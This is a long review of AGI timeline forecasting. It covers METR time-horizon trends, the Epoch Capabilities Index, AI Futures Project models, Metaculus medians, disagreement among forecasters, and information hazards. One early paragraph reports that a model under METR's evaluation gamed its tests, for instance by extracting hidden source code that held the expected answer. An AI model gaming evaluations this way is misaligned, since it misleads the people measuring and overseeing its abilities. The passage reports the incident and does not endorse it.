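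When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The extrapolation above therefore starts from a lower bound, and the true figure might already have been one or two doublings higher.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that METR's test has run out of difficult tasks only at a 50% success threshold. He says it can still measure better models at 80%, and has much more room at 95%. He is right that 50% is a low bar for useful work, and the 80% series should stay informative for longer. But a higher threshold doesn't much change the estimated speed of progress, because 80% horizons have been doubling at nearly the same rate as 50% horizons. METR has not published 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

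Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model exploiting flaws in the test more often than any public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on whether METR counts such attempts as failures, counts them as successes or drops them. None of these choices gives a clean measure of ability, because a model that exploits a flaw may also have been able to do the task honestly.

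METR has since relied less on the original tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five other tasks, including a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from 20 November, contains METR's latest results. Its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

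### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

Nearly all of METR's original tasks have a right answer that a program can check. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the results almost worthless for judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Nobody has to coordinate with colleagues in these tasks, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He also objects that the people METR timed were a small and unrepresentative sample.

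A poor sample of people would mostly shift the level of the horizons, which matters less than their growth. The lack of realism is a more serious complaint, and Kwa and colleagues tested part of it. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel or its environment kept changing. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved about as fast on them as on tidier ones. This gives some reassurance about the trend, although even the messiest tasks had to be simple enough for a program to mark.

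METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use. METR found exponential trends there too, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for the slowest kind of work is a thousand times shorter than software's, it needs about ten doublings to reach software's current level. That would take over three years at four months per doubling, or more than five years at 196 days. For any definition of AGI that covers most cognitive tasks, the date depends on how far other tasks are behind software, which the software trend doesn't measure.

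Naam compares the benchmark with records of how AI companies use their own models. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam accepts that part of the gap may come from how METR times its tasks, since an expert in the relevant field could work up to ten times as fast as a general programmer. Even a tenfold correction would leave the extrapolated horizons three or four times as long as the ones he calculates from real research tasks.

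He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. OpenAI's figures, which iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports, support this only in part:

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
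| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the two rows, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. If the later figures are from October, that horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark's pace. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam's conclusion about slow growth therefore depends on using the 80% horizon, which is extrapolated well below the shortest tasks in the table. Two points per curve are too few to settle the question, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given the agents different work as the models improved.

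In the same data, the agents performed unevenly across tasks, succeeding in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs but only 25% of attempts at writing code to run and serve models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The problem METR ran into at 16 hours affects every benchmark. Scores rise until the leading models get almost everything right. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that its scores no longer show which of those models is better. Kwa and colleagues note that benchmarks are saturating more and more quickly, so a forecaster who relies on a single benchmark can follow the trend only for a short time.

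Epoch AI's answer is to join many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

When models saturate one benchmark, a harder one can replace it on the scale, provided enough models have been tested on both. The ECI therefore has no fixed ceiling, but like the benchmarks it combines, it mostly tests what is easy to grade.

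Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. iXBT reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. This growth is fast but fairly steady, so individual models stand out less. Marcus points out that Mythos Preview, which caused alarm when it reached the top of METR's chart, was close to trend on the ECI.

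Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. The agreement with the four-month estimate is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rule comes from models METR had already measured, but it does suggest that the fast rate since 2024 isn't limited to METR's tasks.

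The main evidence against steady growth in capability comes from inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they used Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes unreleased models, and found that its scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

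Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Naam thinks that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which would raise its own rate of improvement without advancing the frontier. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

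The ECI trend for public models remains steady, and the case for a recent speed-up rests on one company's private results. Outsiders can't check that case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

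Neither the ECI nor the time horizon has a level that is defined as AGI. A forecaster can estimate from the trend when the index will gain another 30 points, but not what a model with that score could do in an office or a laboratory.

### How the AI Futures Project gets a date

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried to supply the missing threshold. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. Alongside the scenario, it published two models of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls them "time horizon extension" and "benchmarks and gaps". The first extended METR's trend to a horizon long enough for such a coder. The second estimated when AI systems would saturate a research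 engineering benchmark, then added time for the differences between the benchmark and the real job.

The critic titotal, whose objection later led the Forecasting Research Institute to reword its LEAP results, published a long critique of both models in June 2025. Much of it concerned the shape of the curve. The time-horizon model gave substantial weight to an accelerating trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, all the doublings together take

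D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10 × D

With D at four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its length today. An AI with a 16-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 21 months. An AI with a one-minute horizon would take 33 months, although its horizon is nearly a thousand times shorter. If the doubling time stayed at four months, the two would take 28 and 67 months. titotal objected that the forecasting model's date therefore barely depended on what AI could currently do, and that neither a strong conceptual reason nor good data supported the curve.

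The forecasters accepted some of the criticism and corrected their model. In July 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, moved his median estimate for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing these corrections and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. The group still considers an accelerating trend a serious possibility. People can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matches them might need an unlimited time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

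METR found that a constant doubling time fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity by a finite date. That weakens the case for acceleration, but the early part of such a curve looks nearly straight on a log scale, so the data can't rule out acceleration later. titotal's point about sensitivity still holds, because a forecast whose date depends on the shape of the curve is mainly a judgment about that shape.

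AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new version released in December, forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, then simulates how quickly the company reaches that level as AI helps more with research.

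By November 2025, Lifland's median for AGI had moved later, to 2035. In April 2026, however, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. New measurements were part of the reason. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone makes the forecast about six months earlier.

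Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit in August that the method has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate:

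months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The threshold is less mysterious than with time horizons, but today's uplift is hard to measure:

| Evidence on uplift in 2026 | Uplift now | Date with Kokotajlo's other estimates |
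|---|---|---|
| METR's study of programmers, upper figure | 1.2 | Spring 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's judgment | 2 | May 2028 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 | Autumn 2027 |

METR thinks its study gave too low a figure, because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the help they get. Lifland and colleagues also tried revenue as a guide, and found that all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. They call this "somewhat encouraging". Their overall forecasts still differed a good deal:

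| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people share a model and discuss the evidence regularly. Their medians are just over two years apart, but their 90% dates are four decades apart.

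### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the many specific predictions that *AI 2027* had made about 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. If that pace continued, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and finish in mid-2029.

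The result depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, and averaging all the individual predictions gave 75%, which they consider a worse guide. By July, newer data had raised the main estimate to about 75%, and in August they put the range at 70% to 90%. Extending the schedule at 75% would put the start in late summer 2027 and the finish around the end of 2028.

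The authors graded their own predictions, but they had published them beforehand and concluded that they had been too optimistic about speed, which makes the exercise fairly credible. It can't test the most important part of the scenario, in which AI does much of the research, because that was not predicted to happen in 2025.

### The November 2026 forecast

METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to change their forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar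 work will exist before 2028.

They take METR's findings to mean that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is roughly the result of attributing 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9 to AI. They estimate that this puts the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is consistent with the earlier grading, which measured several kinds of progress, not just AI's contribution to research.

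| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's skill at choosing research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only simulations that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

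The agreement between the five methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it. If METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other laboratories, is the better estimate, AI's share of the speed-up would be about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose judgment Lifland and Kokotajlo partly rely on, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so a figure of 1.3 would give little reason for a large revision.

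The staff reports need particular care. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. Even if they are right, the company's measured progress has only about doubled, so most of the productivity gain has not yet led to better models.

The earliest date in the table is the least robust. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4%. Keeping only the runs that reached that speed-up leaves a small, unusual set whose later course depends on the assumptions that made them so fast. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model was wrong. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

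Others moved in the same direction, but less far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that many premises behind the most alarming forecasts are still hotly contested. It quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and that the debate needs far more and better evidence.

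The group's forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in AI development, although the group is urging one and the heads of several leading laboratories have backed a call for one. If the laboratories do slow down and there is no Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, it will be impossible to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

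## Where the methods agree and disagree

Forecasting platforms collect estimates continuously, so their forecasts can reflect a new AI model within days, while the latest results of the largest survey of AI researchers took 21 months to publish. Since 2020, Metaculus, the platform cited most often in reviews of AGI timelines, has asked its users when AGI will arrive.

### How Metaculus forms a median

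Anyone can sign up to forecast on Metaculus. For a question about a date, each user spreads probability over the possible years. Metaculus publishes the median of all the forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, as the Community Prediction.

Suppose five people's forecasts centre on 2028, 2029, 2031, 2036 and 2045. The ordinary median is 2031. If the first two people answered recently and each counts three times as much as the others, the weighted median is 2029. The published date can move without anyone changing their mind, because old forecasts lose weight and new people join. The question about general AI, for example, went from about 1,500 forecasters in February 2025 to about 1,900 in October 2026.

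Metaculus users earn a score for accuracy and don't place bets, and the site's *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that it isn't a prediction market. Scoring avoids one problem that Sarma and colleagues see in markets, where a bet on a distant event ties up money for years. Metaculus has a good record on questions that have resolved, but most of those were about the near future.

Metaculus has two questions about AGI. Each requires a single system to pass four tests:

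| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to | Exam questions in many subjects |
| Technical skill | A score in the top quarter on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages | Programming problems |
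| Acting in a world | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a model car from instructions |

These tests are easier to check than "most cognitive tasks", but a system could meet one standard without meeting the other. 80,000 Hours considers the general question too strict because it requires robotics, where progress has been slower, and too loose because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

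The weaker question also has an awkward condition. In an early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A developer that trains on much of the web may find that hard to guarantee, even if its model is very good at mathematics.

### The medians in 2025 and 2026

Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The median for the weaker question moved even more abruptly. The Decoder reported that it was 2050 in early 2020, then fell to October 2042, and about a year later to January 2026. January 2026 has passed, and the question is still open.

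Since early 2025 the medians have moved in both directions. The ranges in brackets run from the 25% date to the 75% date.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | |
| October 2025 | | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
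| October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The first general AI date comes from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the October 2025 date comes from the page of the weaker question, which Anthony (2020) wrote. In those eight months, the general AI median shifted later by 38 months. It had hardly changed by June 2026, according to Metaculus, but by late October it had shifted earlier by 27 months.

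The median is now seven months later than it was in February 2025, but 20 months have passed since then, so the expected wait has fallen from about five years to four.

The weaker question followed a similar course. In the summer of 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a date of May 2027. By June 2026, that forecast had become 13 months later, and it then became almost ten months earlier.

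In the latest forecast for the weaker question, on 26 October 2026, Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the first such system had been announced by 23 September, over a month earlier. The date can be in the past because, under the rules in the early version, the question resolves to the day the developer first described the system, even if judges accept it later. Some forecasters may believe that a qualifying system already exists, while others may not have updated an old forecast.

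Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's general AI question to a market where people bet play money. In April 2026 its expected year was about 2036, three years later than the Metaculus median. An expected year is a mean, which a few very late dates can pull well past the median, so the two crowds may not have disagreed much.

### The latest estimates side by side

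| Method | Event | Date of forecast | Median | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trends (AI Futures Project) | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting platform (Metaculus) | Weakly general AI | October 2026 | September 2027 | Four narrow tests |
| Small poll (Cybernews) | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks like a trained human | October 2026 | 2029 to 2031 | 103 people, who chose time brackets |
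| Compute model (Crox's update of Davidson) | AI that can do all economic tasks | Early 2025 | About 2030 | Depends on a guess about what AI can already do |
| Forecasting platform (Metaculus) | General AI | October 2026 | November 2030 | Four tests, including robotics |
| Expert survey (AI Impacts) | HLMI: every task | December 2024 | 2042 | No major disruption to science |
| Literature review (Epoch AI's pooled judgments) | Mixed | Mostly 2022 | 2045 | Combines different events |
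| Superforecaster panel (LEAP) | AGI, strict definition | Spring 2026 | 2047 | Assumes AGI before 2100 |
| Expert panel (LEAP) | AGI, strict definition | Spring 2026 | 2050 | Assumes AGI before 2100 |
| Expert survey (AI Impacts) | FAOL: every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 | Relies heavily on fitted curves |
| Years of failure (Davidson) | AGI | 2021 | After 2100 | Ignores what AI can do |

The age of a forecast explains only part of the pattern, because the LEAP panel answered in 2026 and still gave some of the latest dates.

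The methods also differ on how likely it is that AGI never arrives. The median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance that most of the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. In February 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 1.7% chance that general AI would arrive after 2199. The gap is large even allowing for LEAP's stricter definition.

### How much of the spread comes from the target

The medians range from 2027 to 2098, a span of 71 years, excluding the model that doesn't account for what AI can do. The medians for the two AI Impacts questions are 56 years apart, although both questions were in the same survey of researchers. Without the question on full automation of labor (FAOL), the span falls to 23 years, or about 30 if LEAP's unconditional median of 2057 replaces its median of 2050.

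Nobody has put one definition to all these groups at the same time, but something close to it happened in 2022. According to 80,000 Hours, the XPT forecasting tournament used the Metaculus definition of general AI. These were the medians that year:

| Group in 2022 | Median for general AI |
|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2039 |
| XPT experts | 2046 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2060 |

The groups were still 21 years apart when the target and the year were the same. Other groups disagree much less. LEAP's experts and superforecasters are three years apart on the same question, and in August 2026 the medians of the three AI Futures forecasters, who share a model, were within 26 months. Different targets therefore explain the largest gaps in the main table, but forecasters with different backgrounds can disagree by two decades about the same event.

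Medians also hide disagreement within a group. Sarma and colleagues cite a LEAP question on whether, by 2040, AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance and another quarter gave it 30%. Different definitions of AGI can't explain that gap, because the question doesn't depend on how AGI is defined.

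Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. They don't measure how often this happens. The XPT tournament offers some support, since its superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured debate.

### What forecasters disagree about

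Sarma and colleagues see the central dispute as whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI. Those who think so point to scaling laws, the pattern in which a model makes fewer prediction errors as developers add computing power and data. The pattern has held over several orders of magnitude, and supporters of this view see no reason in principle for it to fail at any particular size.

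Sceptics answer that better prediction may not lead to general intelligence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models can't plan and have no internal model of how the world works. He proposes systems that learn abstract features of the world by observing it. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

In a stronger version of the sceptical view, current systems also can't invent the methods that would replace them. If that is right, automating AI research would do little to make AGI arrive sooner, because the missing ideas would have to come from people.

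The evidence so far hasn't settled whether AI models can only repeat what they have seen, as sceptics claim. ARC-AGI-2 tests reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles designed to resist memorisation. The best score was roughly 85% in February 2026, and by October Metaculus forecasters expected it to reach 96.5% before the end of the year. That counts against the sceptics' claim, though developers may also have found techniques that suit this type of puzzle. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching models that cost $10 billion or more to train. If those still fail on unfamiliar problems, the sceptics' case becomes stronger.

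Forecasts for the next few years depend more on whether AI speeds up its own development. Some researchers expect gradual acceleration, with small effects visible well before large ones. Others think a feedback loop inside a laboratory could produce years of progress in months. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to slow progress, so that superintelligence might arrive a decade or more after AI research is automated.

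AI could do a growing share of the research without progress speeding up because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the extra work may be needed just to maintain the present pace. In its study of Anthropic, METR tried to measure whether the models themselves were improving faster, which makes the study unusually relevant, but the estimate depended heavily on the method.

Metaculus forecasters are just as unsure how soon superintelligence will follow weakly general AI. Their median is 28 months, with a middle range of eight months to almost ten years. Adding 28 months to September 2027, their median for weakly general AI, gives January 2030. That is ten months before their median for general AI, which should be easier to build than superintelligence. Medians can't strictly be added this way, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general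 AI. Still, the forecasts seem inconsistent with each other.

People disagree about whether rising benchmark scores are good evidence of how well AI does ordinary work. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In an earlier experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them.

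Both experiments used models that developers have since improved on, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do now. But they show why neither test scores nor users' impressions can replace measurements of finished work. Uneven ability also makes it harder to estimate when AGI will arrive. A system that beats people in 80% of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% requires.

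### One shift or several?

Dates from surveys, forecasting platforms and compute models have all moved earlier since 2020. As further support, Sarma and colleagues cite a European assessment they call "independent", which found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. But that assessment reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published both reports, so citing it is another case of double counting.

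The changes of direction in 2025 and 2026 also suggest common causes. In 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and the Metaculus community both moved their median dates for AGI later by three to four years. In 2026, the project's forecasters and Metaculus both moved their dates earlier again, although Metaculus had barely changed by June, two months after the project's first revision. Forecasters who read the same news and each other's forecasts would produce this pattern, but so would careful forecasters who worked alone and responded to the same new models.

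The shift toward shorter timelines mostly reflects one piece of evidence, that AI improved faster than most forecasters expected. Measurements of computing and algorithms add evidence that the inputs to AI had grown faster than Cotra's model assumed. This evidence is only partly separate, because those inputs helped produce the better models. Together, they are good evidence that the forecasts made in 2020 underestimated the speed of progress, but weaker evidence about how much further AI has to go.

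### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of AGI can also affect when AGI arrives, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. Their main example is Moore's law, which Gordon Moore himself called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The semiconductor industry turned his observation about computer chips into a schedule, and companies planned their research around it because they expected competitors to keep up.

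Early AGI forecasts can speed up development by attracting money and talent, or slow it down by leading governments to impose restrictions. In war games held in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

A simple calculation shows how the feedback works. Suppose that new evidence moves the expected date five years earlier, and that every year of movement in the forecast attracts enough investment to bring AGI forward by another fifth of a year. Forecasters notice and move their dates again, and so on. The total shift is

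5 / (1 − 0.2) = 6.25 years

If each year of movement instead leads to rules that delay AGI by half a year, the total is 5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 3.3 years. Nobody has measured either effect, so these numbers are only illustrations.

Reflexivity also makes investment harder to interpret as evidence. Technology companies' enormous spending on AI suggests that they believe their own forecasts, but the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions, and they can use the spending and the predictions to justify each other. A company might also invest heavily without expecting AGI soon, because it would lose too much if it were wrong and a competitor got there first.

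### What counts as evidence

In an online debate in early 2026, a critic argued that short timelines lack evidence by the standard used in public policy, where studies have to survive outside scrutiny and replication. A scenario such as *AI 2027* can persuade readers because each event seems to follow from the last, but an equally coherent story could end differently.

The critic had a similar complaint about improvised forecasting models, and compared them to local politicians' budgets for a new railway. Supporters and opponents can each adjust the expected number of passengers until the project looks good or bad. Forecasters also stretch real measurements, for example by treating METR's software tasks as a guide to all work, or the Metaculus tests as a definition of AGI.

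The main reply was that no neutral standard of evidence separates acceptable arguments from unacceptable ones. Peer-reviewed findings often fail to replicate, and medical researchers learn from animal studies that match human disease only roughly. Benchmarks come from machine learning research and weren't invented to support early AGI dates. On this view, imperfect evidence still deserves some weight, though less. The critic accepted that a few rigorous studies offer a little evidence, but thought it far too little to justify spending charitable money on AI risk.

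The argument had become largely about the burden of proof. The critic wanted extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim and, until that evidence appeared, preferred to fund work with proven benefits. The other side replied that leaving things as they are is also a decision made under uncertainty, and that an investment returning between 0% and 10% may be better than one that reliably returns 1% or 2%. Another objection was that people choosing among uncertain estimates tend to pick ones that are too high, so uncertain benefits should be discounted heavily.

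That is a good reason for caution about spending, but it doesn't favour late dates for AGI. "No AGI before 2060" is also a prediction, and it requires that nobody succeed for more than three decades. The survey dates furthest in the future are weakly supported too, because the AI Impacts estimate for full automation of labor depends heavily on curve-fitting. Someone who rejects every story and improvised model is left with a very wide range of dates, including early ones.

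Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may be in what Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which researchers don't yet agree on what counts as evidence or which questions to ask. If so, more data may not settle the disagreement. Researchers can more easily resolve the complaint about stretched measurements by testing AI on ordinary work and checking whether the trends match.

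## Should reading lists on AGI timelines be withheld?

Readers need to see the reasons for a forecast to check it, but some AI safety researchers think certain reasons should stay private. They worry that a good explanation of why AGI is close could show somebody how to build it, or persuade a company to try, before anyone knows how to make it safe. The same worry might apply to a reading list, because newcomers can use it to find the important work.

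### Information hazards

In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "information hazard" to the risk of harm from spreading true information. He distinguished several kinds. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard because the details themselves are dangerous. The thought that nuclear fission could power a bomb was an idea hazard because a capable government could work out the details from it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that others could already have found. A person looking for a way to do harm has many options to search through, and a hint about the promising ones saves a lot of work.

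A list of published papers is mainly an attention hazard. Anyone can already read the papers, so the list adds only the compiler's opinion of which ones matter.

With AGI, the fear is that well-meaning developers will use the information to build a powerful system before anyone can control it. Keeping an idea from them would be even harder than keeping a virus sequence from a few malicious people, because it would mean hiding the idea from an industry whose staff read many of the same papers and forums as safety researchers.

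### A date, its reasons and two kinds of list

People who talk about withholding "timelines" may mean any of four things, some of which would help a developer much more than others.

| What someone might withhold | Example | What a developer could learn |
|---|---|---|
| A date | A 50% chance of AGI by 2032 | That somebody expects AGI soon |
| The reasons for the date | Two existing techniques will work well together | Possibly a research direction |
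| A list of forecasting papers | Surveys, reviews and trend studies | Which evidence about dates the compiler trusts |
| A list of papers that point to a route to AGI | Papers on neglected methods that the compiler finds promising | Where to look first |

Forecasters can often estimate when a capability will arrive without describing how to build it. Open Philanthropy's 2016 study focused mostly on what machines would be able to do, and much less on how they would do it. Open Philanthropy also thought capabilities were probably easier to forecast than technical solutions, because people have stronger economic incentives to reach a capability than to reach it by one particular method. Surveys and capability trends have the same focus. For example, METR's chart shows how fast time horizons are growing, but not how to build a model with a longer one.

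Models based on inputs reveal a little more. Anyone who accepted the biological anchors model in 2020 had a reason to spend more on computing. The model that counts research insights comes closest to describing a route to AGI, because it starts from a list of discoveries that its compilers consider important, but those discoveries are all already public.

The published debate is mostly about whether to withhold reasons and research ideas. Nobody seems to have argued at any length about whether to withhold a reading list of timeline research, so applying that debate's arguments to reading lists is an inference.

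### Advice to keep quiet

Much of the debate goes back to Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who later scored the predictions about 2025 under the name jessicata. In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, she described private conversations about AI risk with people who feared that a rival such as DeepMind or China would soon develop AGI. They thought strategy had to stay private so that others wouldn't get the wrong ideas. Taylor thought these claims had little evidence.

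In 2021 she published a more personal account, in which she recalled being discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when AI would be developed. She was told that a real conversation about the subject among rationalists, an online community with a strong interest in AI risk, would make AI come sooner. This goes further than the usual concern about technical details, because the post was meant to estimate a date.

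Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that she had misunderstood or misconstrued some conversations. His examples were about other subjects, so they neither support nor undermine her memory of being discouraged from writing about timelines.

A similar recollection appeared in December 2025. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), by MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky, asked whether anyone who expected AGI within 30 years had controlled substantial funding at Open Philanthropy before ChatGPT. One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or regarded as senior advisers on AI. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important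 to get involved with but not that it was dangerous.

The commenter gave no names or other details because the talk was confidential, so outsiders can't check who spoke, how short the timelines were, or whether Open Philanthropy's own staff agreed. Taylor's account is also one person's memory. The two recollections are reasonable evidence that some people gave this kind of advice, but they don't show how common it was or whether anyone's forecast would have changed if the speakers had spoken openly.

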